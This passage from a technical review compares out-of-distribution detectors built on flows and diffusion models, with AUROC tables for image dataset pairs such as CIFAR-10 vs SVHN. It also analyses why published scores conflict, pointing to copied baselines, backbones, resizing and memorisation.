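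| SVHN vs CIFAR-100 | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.953 | 0.881 | 0.965 | 0.945 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.910 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.634 | 0.795 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.997 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.636 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-100 | 0.956 | 0.927 | 0.998 | 0.979 | 0.671 | 0.778 |
| **Average of the nine** | 0.928 | 0.928 | 0.918 | 0.868 | 0.832 | 0.742 |
| **Without CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100** | 0.972 | 0.968 | 0.959 | 0.901 | 0.868 | 0.768 |

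The last two rows are recalculated from the individual pairs. DoSE and typicality use Glow, and the DoSE values are for the version with a support vector machine. Heng and colleagues ran their own implementations of MSMA, LMD and DDPM-OOD, based on public code.

DoSE and MSMA score nearly the same, whether or not the near pair is included. Their designs are also similar, except that DoSE takes its statistics from a flow and MSMA from a diffusion model. So, at least in this table, using a diffusion model gives no advantage on far shifts. The choice of statistics still matters, since DoSE reached only 0.432 on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA when Bomatter and colleagues computed it from a flow-matching model.

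DiffPath's average depends heavily on the pairs that include CelebA, the face dataset its single network was trained on. When Heng and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet instead, the average over all twelve pairs fell from 0.931 to 0.850. On the six pairs without CelebA it fell only slightly, from 0.883 to 0.857. On the six with CelebA it fell from 0.979 to 0.844, and the score for CIFAR-10 vs CelebA fell from 0.897 to 0.502. A network borrowed for a new kind of image will probably score closer to the ImageNet results. On the nine shared pairs, the ImageNet network averages 0.826, about the same as the single-image typicality test.

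LMD is almost perfect when CelebA is the ID dataset, perhaps because the faces are centred, which makes the masked regions easy to predict. The contents of CIFAR-10 photographs are harder to predict, and LMD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA is 0.557. DDPM-OOD loses most on the two pairs where SVHN digits are the outliers, as expected of a detector that relies on reconstruction error.

In the same table, WAIC averages 0.601 and the likelihood ratio 0.524, both with Glow. The likelihood ratio's average may be too low. Two of its entries, 0.064 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.520 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, are identical to the values that Morningstar and colleagues measured for Glow's raw likelihood. Either the ratio performed no differently from raw likelihood on these pairs or someone copied the wrong numbers. Ren and colleagues had reported 0.931 for the ratio on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, using PixelCNN++.

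### EigenScore and DUO on far shifts

Javid and colleagues also use twelve pairs, but they leave out Textures and add CIFAR-100 as a fourth ID dataset. The order of the detectors changes completely. DoSE drops from a tie for first place to below every detector designed for diffusion models, because the groups prepared the data and ran the detectors differently. The next table also includes Shoushtari and colleagues' published results for their own detector, EigenScore.

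| Test pair | DUO | EigenScore | EigenScore (own paper) | DDPM-OOD | DiffPath | Typicality | DoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.922 | 1.000 | 0.676 | 0.630 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-100 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.928 | 1.000 | 0.655 | 0.615 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 1.000 | 0.888 | 0.896 | 0.992 | 0.964 | 0.773 | 0.808 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.876 | 0.880 | 0.884 | 0.618 | 0.554 | 0.558 | 0.504 |
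| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.986 | 0.810 | 0.825 | 0.944 | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.752 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.885 | 0.469 | 0.456 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 0.657 | 0.642 | 0.652 | 0.462 | 0.475 | 0.538 | 0.491 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.683 | 0.870 | 0.724 | 0.648 | 0.777 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CelebA | 0.544 | 0.427 | 0.700 | 0.496 | 0.887 | 0.464 | 0.520 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.963 | 0.919 | 0.957 | 0.911 |
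| SVHN vs CIFAR-100 | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.981 | 0.972 | 0.941 | 0.961 | 0.904 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.328 | 0.994 | 0.956 |
| **Average, as published** | 0.897 | 0.838 | 0.869 | 0.817 | 0.784 | 0.701 | 0.693 |
| **Ten far pairs** | 0.923 | 0.854 | 0.887 | 0.873 | 0.838 | 0.731 | 0.733 |

The two papers are not independent measurements, because eight baseline rows in the DUO paper, including those for DoSE, typicality, DDPM-OOD and DiffPath, are identical to those Shoushtari and colleagues had already published. Neither paper includes MSMA or the likelihood ratio. Javid and colleagues call EigenScore the strongest baseline, but they did not run MSMA, the diffusion detector with the highest average in the earlier table.

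EigenScore's second place in the DUO paper depends on the near pairs. Without CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 and its reverse, its average of 0.854 is lower than DDPM-OOD's 0.873 and also lower than the 0.870 of DiffPathV2, a later detector based on diffusion paths. Its own paper gives it a better far-shift average, 0.887, after its inventors had tuned some of the settings on a validation set. With fixed settings, they measured an overall average of 0.834. Most of the difference comes from CIFAR-100 vs CelebA, where the AUROC is 0.448 with the fixed settings and 0.700 in the main table. (The twelve values in that table average 0.867, not the printed 0.869.)

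About two thirds of DUO's lead over EigenScore comes from the three pairs with SVHN as the outliers. DUO combines reconstruction error with the sensitivity of the intermediate layer. Javid and colleagues also tested each measurement alone, which helps explain the lead. With SVHN as the outliers and CelebA, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the ID datasets, reconstruction error had AUROCs of 0.558, 0.148 and 0.122, while sensitivity had 0.997, 0.988 and 0.899. With SVHN as the ID dataset, reconstruction error did better, with AUROCs of at least 0.993 against 0.861 to 0.900 for sensitivity. DUO is strong on far shifts largely because the two measurements fail on different pairs. Over all twelve pairs, reconstruction error alone averaged 0.704, sensitivity alone 0.856, and the combination 0.897.

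A single dataset pair can determine the ranking. DiffPath scores 0.328 on SVHN vs CelebA in the DUO paper, but Heng and colleagues measured 0.979. Using their value would raise DiffPath's average from 0.784 to 0.838, the same as EigenScore's. DiffPath also has the highest average in the table when CIFAR-100 is the ID dataset, 0.695 against 0.680 for DUO, entirely because it scores 0.887 on faces.

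How large, then, is the far-shift advantage of the newest diffusion detectors over a corrected flow? The nine pairs in the first table all appear in the second too, so we can at least compare published results for the same datasets:

| Detector and source | Nine pairs | Eight far pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DUO, Javid and colleagues | 0.969 | 0.980 |
| DoSE, Heng and colleagues | 0.928 | 0.972 |
| MSMA, Heng and colleagues | 0.928 | 0.968 |
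| EigenScore, Shoushtari and colleagues | 0.930 | 0.936 |
| EigenScore, Javid and colleagues | 0.925 | 0.931 |
| DoSE, Javid and colleagues | 0.726 | 0.754 |

DUO beats DoSE on far shifts by 0.226 if we use the lower results for DoSE, but by only 0.008 if we use the higher ones, which is too small to mean much across different experimental setups. EigenScore beats DoSE on far shifts only if we use the lower results. The uncertainty about DoSE's performance is therefore far larger than DUO's lead under the higher results.

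Javid and colleagues also ran several far-shift tests without any of the corrected baselines. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID data and took outliers from Textures and from two collections of scene photographs, LSUN and iSUN. EigenScore did better than DUO on every one of the four scene pairs, averaging 0.927 against 0.895. DUO still had the higher average over all six pairs, 0.893 against 0.848, because it scored 0.947 and 0.832 on Textures, where EigenScore scored 0.756 and 0.627.

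Larger images gave less consistent results for most detectors. With 256-by-256-pixel FFHQ portraits as the ID data, DUO scored 0.999 on both animal faces and microscope images. DiffPath scored 0.998 on the microscope images but 0.593 on the animal faces, and EigenScore scored 0.899 and 0.532 respectively. With 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet photographs as the ID data, DUO scored 0.952 on SVHN and 0.813 on Textures, while DiffPathV2 scored 0.860 on Textures. DDPM-OOD scored 0.208 on SVHN, which means it usually rated SVHN images as less novel than ImageNet images. These results favour DUO over other diffusion detectors, but DoSE and typicality weren't tested at these image sizes, so DUO can't be compared with them here.

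### CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, and the reverse

The near pair gives the newest detectors a much clearer lead. The following AUROCs are all for CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-100 as the outliers:

| Detector | AUROC | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Raw diffusion likelihood | 0.521 | Heng and colleagues |
| DoSE, Glow | 0.571 | Morningstar and colleagues |
| DiffPath | 0.590 | Heng and colleagues |
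| LMD | 0.604 | Heng and colleagues |
| MSMA | 0.615 | Heng and colleagues |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.618 | Javid and colleagues |
| Input complexity, Glow | 0.736 | Serrà and colleagues |
| DUO | 0.876 | Javid and colleagues |
| EigenScore | 0.880 | Javid and colleagues |

The 0.736 for input complexity is inflated because its in-distribution (ID) scores came from training images. Javid and colleagues calibrate and test on separate, held-out ID images, so memorisation of training images should not explain the results for EigenScore and DUO.

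The difference between those two is not meaningful, because with 500 ID images and 500 outliers per pair, an AUROC near 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.01. But their lead over the other diffusion detectors is more than twenty times as large. At least one older generative model had already come close to their results. Heng and colleagues list 0.830 for an energy-based model, a network trained to output a single number for each image that acts as an unnormalised log density. Two other energy-based models in their table scored 0.500 and 0.620, so this family does not reliably detect new classes either.

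Detection is much less successful when the datasets swap roles. On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, EigenScore falls to 0.642 and DUO to 0.657. They are still the best two detectors in the comparison, but each ranks an in-distribution image and a novel one in the wrong order about one time in three. LMD scores 0.569, while DDPM-OOD (0.462) and DiffPath (0.475) are slightly below chance.

One likely reason for the drop is that CIFAR-100 is broader ID data than CIFAR-10. Its hundred classes leave fewer kinds of animals and objects unrepresented, and they include close relatives of CIFAR-10's cats, horses and trucks. The signal was also weaker on CIFAR-100 in a test without outliers, which fits this explanation. To choose a layer for DUO, Javid and colleagues measured how well each layer's sensitivity separated upright ID photographs from rotated or flipped copies. The best layer reached an average AUROC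 of 0.87 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.73 on CIFAR-100.

The same asymmetry appeared outside images. Javid and colleagues tested DUO on recorded movements of three simulated robots, using diffusion models trained to plan such movements. One ID dataset, medium, contained recordings from a controller of medium skill, and another, medium-replay, contained recordings made while a controller was learning to reach that level. With medium as the ID data, DUO detected medium-replay recordings with AUROCs of 0.869, 0.991 and 0.940. With the roles reversed, the AUROCs were 0.513, 0.579 and 0.516. The broader medium-replay dataset already includes medium-skill movements, so little distinguishes the medium recordings from it. DUO detected random movements with AUROCs of at least 0.997 in every case.

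### Why a change of class is hard to detect in pixels

A likelihood adds up how predictable every colour value is, and most of those values have little to do with the class. Photographs of foxes and dogs both contain fur, grass, soft shadows and edges, so a model that has learned to predict these in dogs will predict them almost as well in foxes. Only the arrangement of the parts is unfamiliar, and it accounts for a small share of the likelihood.

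Suppose the NLLs of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs have a standard deviation of 0.6 bits per dimension, or about 1,840 bits per image. This is the invented figure used earlier for the typicality test. If an unfamiliar class adds 100 bits to an image's NLL and changes nothing else, the outliers' mean moves by only 0.05 standard deviations. The AUROC would then be 0.515, assuming both groups follow Gaussian distributions. To reach 0.88, the new class would have to add about 3,060 bits, which is almost as large as the gap under Glow between CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN digits, two sets of images that look very different.

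Reconstruction error has the same weakness when it sums squared errors over all pixels. DDPM-OOD's AUROCs on the two near pairs, 0.618 and 0.462, suggest that its score hardly depends on the ID dataset. CIFAR-100 images tend to receive the higher outlier scores whichever dataset the model was trained on. The two AUROCs add up to 1.08, close to the 1 expected from a score that ignores the ID data. For EigenScore and DUO, the sums are 1.52 and 1.53.

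Two-sided detectors such as DoSE and MSMA also have this problem, because statistics that summarise the whole image are almost the same for both datasets.

EigenScore and DUO use only the few strongest directions in which the output or an internal layer can change. This leaves out most of the small, independent uncertainties about individual pixels, which are spread over many directions. A change in the large-scale content of the image is more likely to appear among the strongest directions. On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, Shoushtari and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.871 for EigenScore with the largest eigenvalue alone and 0.869 with three. In DUO, reconstruction error alone scored 0.601 on this pair and sensitivity alone scored 0.861. When Javid and colleagues replaced the three largest eigenvalues with the sum of all 32, the average over the twelve pairs fell from 0.897 to 0.862.

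Some direct evidence also suggests that DUO's signal concerns the kind of object shown. Javid and colleagues grouped the network's internal activations for CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters without using labels. They perturbed noisy test images and compared the network's response along its most sensitive direction with the resulting change in cluster membership. The response matched this change better than it matched a random combination of features. This would be expected if the denoiser treats an unfamiliar animal as ambiguous between several familiar ones, like a point midway between two sheets of ID data. But clusters of activations are not classes, so the experiment does not establish that the ambiguity is between classes.

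The noise level also matters, because heavy noise removes the details that distinguish similar objects. Shoushtari and colleagues found that extending EigenScore from five noise levels to ten lowered its AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 from 0.869 to 0.819.

### TinyImageNet

TinyImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs of 200 kinds of objects and animals. Several papers use it as a second source of near-shift outliers, but researchers have to shrink the images to compare them with CIFAR images.

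| Detector | CIFAR-10 vs TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs TinyImageNet | Average with the two CIFAR pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 0.570 | 0.457 | 0.527 |
| LMD | 0.592 | 0.558 | 0.580 |
| DiffPath | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.754 |
| EigenScore | 0.899 | 0.755 | 0.794 |
| DUO | 0.952 | 0.855 | 0.835 |
| EigenScore (own paper) | 0.973 | 0.888 | 0.849 |

All rows but the last come from Javid and colleagues. DUO has the highest near-shift average in their results, but Shoushtari and colleagues published higher results for EigenScore.

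DiffPath's results are suspicious. It is at chance when the outliers come from CIFAR-100 or CIFAR-10 and almost perfect when they come from TinyImageNet, even though all three datasets contain everyday objects and animals. In their own near-shift test, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and a network trained on ImageNet, Heng and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.607 for DiffPath over CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The same version scored 0.580 on CIFAR-100 in their main table, so its AUROC on TinyImageNet must have been around 0.63.

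Resizing could produce such a difference. Heng and colleagues found that enlarging CIFAR-10 images to 64 by 64 pixels blurs them, while shrinking CelebA images to that size does not. On CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, the ImageNet version of DiffPath scored 0.999 with these mismatched images, but 0.502 when they processed both datasets the same way. Nobody has shown that this happened with TinyImageNet, but a detector could reach 0.99 there just by recognising how the images were shrunk. The EigenScore and DUO results could also partly reflect resizing. On the two CIFAR pairs, where no resizing is needed, DUO averages 0.767 and EigenScore 0.761 (0.768 in the EigenScore paper).

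### What labels and pretraining add

Heng and colleagues compared DiffPath with four detectors that start from a trained classifier. The best of them on CIFAR-10, KNN, takes an image's feature vector from near the end of the classifier and measures its distance to the closest feature vectors of training images. KNN averaged 0.907 against CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, while DiffPath averaged 0.607. Training on labels makes a network's features reflect the differences between a cat and a dog and leave out most of what they have in common. Heng and colleagues suggest this is why classifiers are better suited to near shifts, while generative models learn the whole data distribution.

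In the second near-shift test, by contrast, DiffPath averaged 0.845 and the best classifier-based detector 0.818. The test used TinyImageNet as the ID dataset and two collections of unfamiliar objects as outliers. DiffPath had an advantage because its network had been trained on ImageNet, which includes TinyImageNet's photographs. DUO uses no labels, yet its average of 0.914 on the two CIFAR-10 tests is similar to KNN's 0.907. These two scores may not be directly comparable, since the two research groups may have prepared and selected the images differently.

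Diffusion models can also calculate the likelihood of an image's features. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) use a pretrained network to convert each image into a feature vector. They train a diffusion model on the vectors of ID images and use its deterministic differential equation to calculate the likelihood of a new vector. They report that plain likelihood can perform about as well as the leading detectors in this setting. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly trains a diffusion model on the features of a ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier.

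Calculating the likelihood on encoder features removes the main obstacle to detecting new classes in pixels. The feature vector has far fewer entries than the image, and a good encoder uses few of them for the exact pattern of fur or grass. In the example with 100 extra bits, the shift in the mean stays the same while the ordinary variation between images shrinks, so the AUROC rises. This also shows that a diffusion likelihood can be useful for detection, though a lot depends on the space in which it is calculated.

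But the encoder uses information that the unsupervised rule excludes, because a classifier trained on the ID dataset needs a label for every training image. A detector that uses its features should be compared with KNN, which uses the same labels, rather than with DUO or DoSE. KNN reaches 0.907 without a diffusion model, so only an improvement over this simple distance would show that the diffusion likelihood helps.

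An encoder trained without labels on a large image collection needs no ID labels, but it may have learned about the outliers. If the collection includes ImageNet, the encoder has probably been trained on the TinyImageNet photographs, and it has certainly learned features for many of the objects that the test treats as new. Using such an encoder is acceptable in a product whose builder can use any public network, but building a detector from the ID dataset alone is a different task.

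### Does density answer the right question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to detectors built on classifiers. A classifier's uncertainty indicates whether an input is hard to assign to one of the known classes, and a distance between features indicates whether the features are unusual. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from another distribution. A network trained to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the picture contains a feature that distinguishes the two animals. The objection applies equally to a diffusion model trained on a classifier's features, because it cannot recover a difference that the classifier's encoder has discarded.

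They argue that generative models have fundamental limitations too. For density scores, a short calculation supports this. If $p$ is the ID density and $q$ the outlier density, the best possible detector ranks inputs by the ratio

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test for outliers ranks inputs by $q(x)/p(x)$, where $q$ is the density of the outliers and $p$ is the density of the in-distribution data. Raw likelihood ranks inputs by $1/p(x)$, which gives the same order only if $q$ is constant over those inputs. A density detector therefore works as if outliers were spread evenly over the whole space, but real outliers, such as images of house numbers, are not.

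The one-pixel example from earlier, with a variance of 1 for ID values and 0.25 for outliers, shows how much this can lower AUROC. A detector that uses the exact $p$ flags values far from 0 and reaches an AUROC of only 0.295. The best detector flags values close to 0, where the ratio is highest, and reaches 0.705. Better training could not close this gap, because the density model already has no error. But choosing to flag values near 0 requires some knowledge of the outliers.

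Input complexity in effect replaces the missing $q$ with a file compressor, and the likelihood ratio replaces it with a model of damaged images. The correction works when real outliers resemble what these models predict, but it can make the ranking worse when they don't. The other detectors assume that outliers have unusual statistics or make the denoiser more uncertain or more sensitive.

The objection is right that none of these scores measures foreignness itself. But a score can rest on a false assumption about outliers and still rank them correctly, as DoSE did on eight far pairs, with an average of 0.972.

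Detectors are less likely to score well by such luck on near shifts, and some of these shifts limit the AUROC that any detector can reach. If a share $\pi$ of the outliers follows the same distribution as the ID data, those outliers can only be ranked at random, so the AUROC can't be higher than $1-\pi/2$. With 40% of the outliers indistinguishable from ID data, the maximum is 0.8. This share is unknown for CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. The classes are different by design, so a good enough detector could in principle separate them completely, and the 0.657 that DUO reaches is more likely a limit of current scores than of the data. In the robot recordings, where medium-skill movements are part of the ID dataset, the maximum AUROC may be close to chance.

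## Why does the same detector score differently in different papers?

DoSE either matches DUO on far shifts or trails it by more than 20 points (a point is 0.01 AUROC), depending on who measured them. Conflicts of this size are common. CIFAR-10 vs SVHN is useful for tracing them because nearly every group reports it and both datasets already use 32 by 32 pixel images.

### The conflicting scores on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN

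Values in bold come from a detector's inventors. (The inventors of the typicality test published detection rates instead of AUROCs.)

| Detector | Usual backbone | AUROC on that kind of backbone | AUROC on another backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | PixelCNN++ | **0.931**, Ren and colleagues | 0.299 on a later coupling flow, Kamkari and colleagues; 0.064 on Glow, Morningstar and colleagues |
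| Input complexity | Glow | **0.950**, Serrà and colleagues | 0.921 on diffusion, Heng and colleagues; 0.835 on a later coupling flow, Kamkari and colleagues; 0.782 on flow matching, Bomatter and colleagues; 0.540 on diffusion, Javid and colleagues |
| Typicality, single image | Glow | 0.870, Morningstar and colleagues; 0.845, Serrà and colleagues; 0.714, Javid and colleagues | 0.901 on diffusion, Dauncey and colleagues; 0.790 on flow matching, Bomatter and colleagues |
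| WAIC | Glow | **1.000**, Choi and colleagues; 0.760, Javid and colleagues; 0.143, Morningstar and colleagues | 0.332 on flow matching, Bomatter and colleagues |
| DoSE | Glow | **0.973** with kernel estimates and **0.955** with a support vector machine, Morningstar and colleagues; 0.752, Javid and colleagues | 0.802 on flow matching, Bomatter and colleagues |
| DDPM-OOD | Diffusion | **0.979**, Graham and colleagues; 0.944, Javid and colleagues; 0.390, Heng and colleagues | |
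| LMD | Diffusion | 0.992, Heng and colleagues; 0.821, Javid and colleagues | |
| DiffPath | Diffusion, trained on CelebA | **0.910**, Heng and colleagues; 0.729, Javid and colleagues | |
| EigenScore | Diffusion | **0.825**, Shoushtari and colleagues; 0.810, Javid and colleagues | |

Changing the backbone explains only part of the spread, because WAIC scores range from 0.143 to 1.000 on Glow alone, and DDPM-OOD scores range from 0.390 to 0.979 on diffusion models.

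### Copied results

Heng and colleagues ran some baselines themselves but took the results for WAIC, typicality, the likelihood ratio and DoSE from Morningstar and colleagues. Barkley and colleagues then took baseline scores from Heng and colleagues' table to compare with SCOPED. Readers who see the same score in several papers may think that several groups confirmed it, when only one measured it. The EigenScore and DUO papers also share baseline rows, which can mislead readers in the same way.

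Copying scores also puts results from differently prepared images side by side. On CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, DoSE's 0.995 comes from Morningstar and colleagues' version of the faces, while the MSMA and DiffPath scores come from Heng and colleagues' version. Raw likelihood is a useful check because it involves no detector design. It separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.914 under Morningstar and colleagues' Glow, 0.756 under Choi and colleagues' single Glow, and 0.391 under Kamkari and colleagues' flow. No group has reached 0.6 with diffusion or flow matching.

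The models may explain these differences, but so may the way the faces were shrunk. Shrinking a photograph by dropping pixels leaves jagged edges, which make the image harder to predict and lower its likelihood. Averaging neighbouring pixels gives a smoother image with a higher likelihood. Morningstar and colleagues do not specify which method they used in their description of their datasets. If their faces were unusually jagged, DoSE also had an easier task than in later papers, where it scored 0.432 and 0.456 on this pair.

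DoSE and MSMA remain nearly tied when the face images are excluded. On the three far pairs in Heng and colleagues' table that involve only CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, DoSE averages 0.961 and MSMA 0.971.

### Different backbones

The effect of the backbone is clearest for the likelihood ratio. Ren and colleagues obtained 0.931 with PixelCNN++, while Morningstar and colleagues obtained 0.064 with Glow. Morningstar and colleagues followed the original procedure and corrupted 15% of the values, which is in the middle of the range that Ren and colleagues had found to work.

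The 0.064 is identical to the AUROC of Glow's raw likelihood, but this is unlikely to be a copying error. Morningstar and colleagues tested eight sets of outliers with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. The ratio and the raw likelihood have the same AUROC to three decimals on seven of them. On the eighth, a 32-pixel version of ImageNet, the ratio scores 0.795 and the raw likelihood 0.794, so the two columns must have been calculated separately. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, subtracting the background model's likelihood seems to have hardly changed the order of the images. With SVHN as the ID dataset, it made the order worse, and the AUROC on SVHN vs CIFAR-10 fell from 0.990 to 0.819.

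Morningstar and colleagues suspect that the method needs an autoregressive model, whose likelihood may separate more easily into a background part and a semantic part. The evidence fits this explanation, since two groups got good results with PixelCNN++ and two groups that used flows scored below 0.3. The backbone therefore explains the gap between 0.931 and 0.064, although nobody has shown why the background model has so little influence with Glow.

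The backbone probably also explains why DoSE fell from 0.973 to 0.802 on flow matching. Bomatter and colleagues fitted the kernel estimates to only 10,000 training images, but they checked and found that this made little difference.

DiffPath's score depends on how its single network was trained. In Heng and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, its AUROC was 0.939 with a network trained on CIFAR-10, 0.910 with CelebA, 0.856 with ImageNet and 0.742 with SVHN. The number of steps along the path mattered much less, with AUROCs between 0.896 and 0.916 from 5 to 50 steps. Javid and colleagues also trained on CelebA, but used EDM, a different recipe for training diffusion models, and measured 0.729. Changing the training data can lower the score by as much, so the change of recipe may well explain the lower result, but nobody has compared the two recipes directly.

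### WAIC's perfect score

Choi and colleagues reported an AUROC of 1.000 for WAIC, and no later group has come close. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glows and could not reproduce the result. They also pointed out that no rigorous argument shows why WAIC should measure how well an input fits a model. Morningstar and colleagues, who also trained five Glows, report 0.143 in their table but 0.06 in their text. Bomatter and colleagues measured 0.332 with five flow-matching models.

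The formula makes such differences between papers likely. In the earlier calculation, the variance between the five models cancelled the digits' lead in likelihood when the standard deviation was 48 nats. At half that standard deviation, the variance is 576, a quarter of the lead, and the detector still treats the digits as familiar. At twice that standard deviation, the variance is 9,216, four times the lead, and the detector flags nearly all the digits as novel. A moderate change in how much the models' likelihoods vary can therefore move the AUROC from near 0 to near 1.

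Many training details could cause such a change. For example, Morningstar and colleagues penalised large weights to stop their models memorising the training images, and this may also have made the five models more alike. The formula's sensitivity explains why the published results can differ so much, but it does not identify which detail of the original experiment produced the perfect score.

### Resizing only one dataset

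Enlarging one dataset's images and shrinking another's can also produce a nearly perfect score. Heng and colleagues noticed this with their ImageNet network, which takes 64 by 64 pixel images. Enlarging CIFAR-10 images to that size blurs them, because the new pixels are mixtures of their neighbours, while the CelebA faces shrink and stay sharp.

The remedy is to shrink the faces to 32 by 32 pixels first and then enlarge both datasets to 64 by 64. The AUROCs for DiffPath changed as follows:

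| Test pair | Only one dataset enlarged | Both datasets treated alike |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 vs Textures | 0.999 | 0.841 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-100 | 0.998 | 0.843 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| Average over all twelve pairs | 0.942 | 0.850 |

The apparent success on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA came entirely from the blur. Correcting this error lowered the average score over twelve pairs by 9 points, although several pairs were unaffected because both datasets started at the same size. CIFAR-10 vs SVHN is one of these pairs and scored 0.856 with or without the correction, so the error can't explain the conflicting scores on that pair.

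Bomatter and colleagues cite this finding and shrink the larger images to match the smaller ones. Javid and colleagues resize images to 32 by 32 pixels where necessary and follow the EigenScore protocol where possible, so both papers should treat CelebA the same way in their main benchmarks. Only the faces are resized, and they are shrunk, so no blur from enlargement can arise. Shrinking can still leave its own traces, and Heng and colleagues' remedy does not remove them because it also shrinks only the faces.

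The test with 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet photographs as ID data is more worrying. SVHN digits are 32 by 32 pixels, so Javid and colleagues had to enlarge them, while they had to shrink the ImageNet photographs. Heng and colleagues warned about this combination, and Javid and colleagues don't describe any step that would give both datasets the same blur. Blurred images are easy to reconstruct, so blur in the digits could explain DDPM-OOD's AUROC of 0.208 on this pair. It could also have contributed to DUO's 0.952.

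### Differences without a known cause

The two later measurements of DDPM-OOD, 0.390 and 0.944, use diffusion models and the same two datasets. Comparing them on other pairs narrows down the problem:

| Test pair | Heng and colleagues | Javid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.972 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.986 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.659 | 0.642 |
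| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.636 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.390 | 0.944 |

The groups' results nearly agree when SVHN is the ID dataset but differ widely when it supplies the outliers. SVHN digits are easy to denoise, and the two versions of the detector probably differ in how well they correct for this. Small details may explain the gap. In Javid and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the simple squared error that DUO uses for reconstruction scored 0.148, while DDPM-OOD, which adds a perceptual distance and a full denoising chain, scored 0.944. If a version lost part of the benefit of either addition, SVHN images could again score as more normal than CIFAR-10 images.

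Heng and colleagues say they re-implemented the detector from open-source code, which isn't enough detail to identify the difference. Both groups list 350 runs of the network per image, so a shorter denoising chain probably doesn't explain the gap. The inventors of DDPM-OOD reported 0.979, which is close to 0.944, so the 0.390 probably understates what the method can do.

LMD is harder to judge because neither paper's scores are consistently higher. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, Heng and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.992, while Javid and colleagues report 0.821. On CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, Javid and colleagues report the higher score, 0.834 compared with 0.557. The scores on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 are almost the same, at 0.604 for Heng and colleagues and 0.601 for Javid and colleagues. Both groups say they used official code where it was available. They may have used different networks, masks or versions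 of the CelebA images, but no published experiment shows which of these explains the differences.

The low scores of the Glow baselines in Javid and colleagues' paper matter most for comparing diffusion detectors with corrected flows. DoSE scored an AUROC of 0.752, while its inventors reported 0.955 and 0.973. Typicality scored 0.714, although two other groups had measured 0.845 and 0.870. Javid and colleagues used the same scoring protocol and type of flow as Morningstar and colleagues. They tested on 500 ID images and 500 outliers, so an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.03, which is far too small to explain the difference.

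Memorisation may be one reason. Both detectors compare a new image with the model's values on its training images. Morningstar and colleagues found that Glow memorised these images to an extreme degree unless they penalised large weights, and they checked for memorisation before testing. Suppose a Glow trained without this penalty has an average NLL of 3.10 bits per dimension on its training images (an invented number), 3.46 on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 on SVHN digits. The average photograph is then 0.36 from the training average, and the average digit is 0.71 from it. Without memorisation, these distances would be about 0 and 1.07, making the digits much easier to recognise.

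Memorisation could also explain why WAIC did better in the same paper, at 0.760, since networks that overfit often disagree more on new images. This is a guess, though. Javid and colleagues describe how they scored the baselines but not how Glow was trained, and nobody has tested how strongly the penalty affects these detectors.

The raw diffusion likelihood results in the same paper are also unusual. Three other groups measured AUROCs between 0.064 and 0.105 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and at least 0.980 in the reverse direction. Javid and colleagues report 0.545 and 0.635, so their likelihoods hardly separate the datasets in either direction. Correcting for input complexity changes none of their twelve AUROCs by more than 0.02, although every other group that tried it saw large changes on some pairs. Very noisy likelihood estimates could move the AUROCs towards 0.5, but the cause is unknown. Their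 low averages for these two baselines, 0.584 and 0.576, are therefore weak evidence against likelihood methods.

### What the error bars leave out

The papers report uncertainty in different ways, and some do not report it at all:

- **Heng and colleagues.** Their comparison gives one number for each pair, without repeated runs or confidence intervals.
- **Morningstar and colleagues.** They trained five models for each dataset and report that all five runs of DoSE with kernel estimates beat all five runs of every competing method on the hard pairs. If two methods were equally good, this would happen by chance about once in 250 comparisons. Their main table does not show how much the five runs varied.
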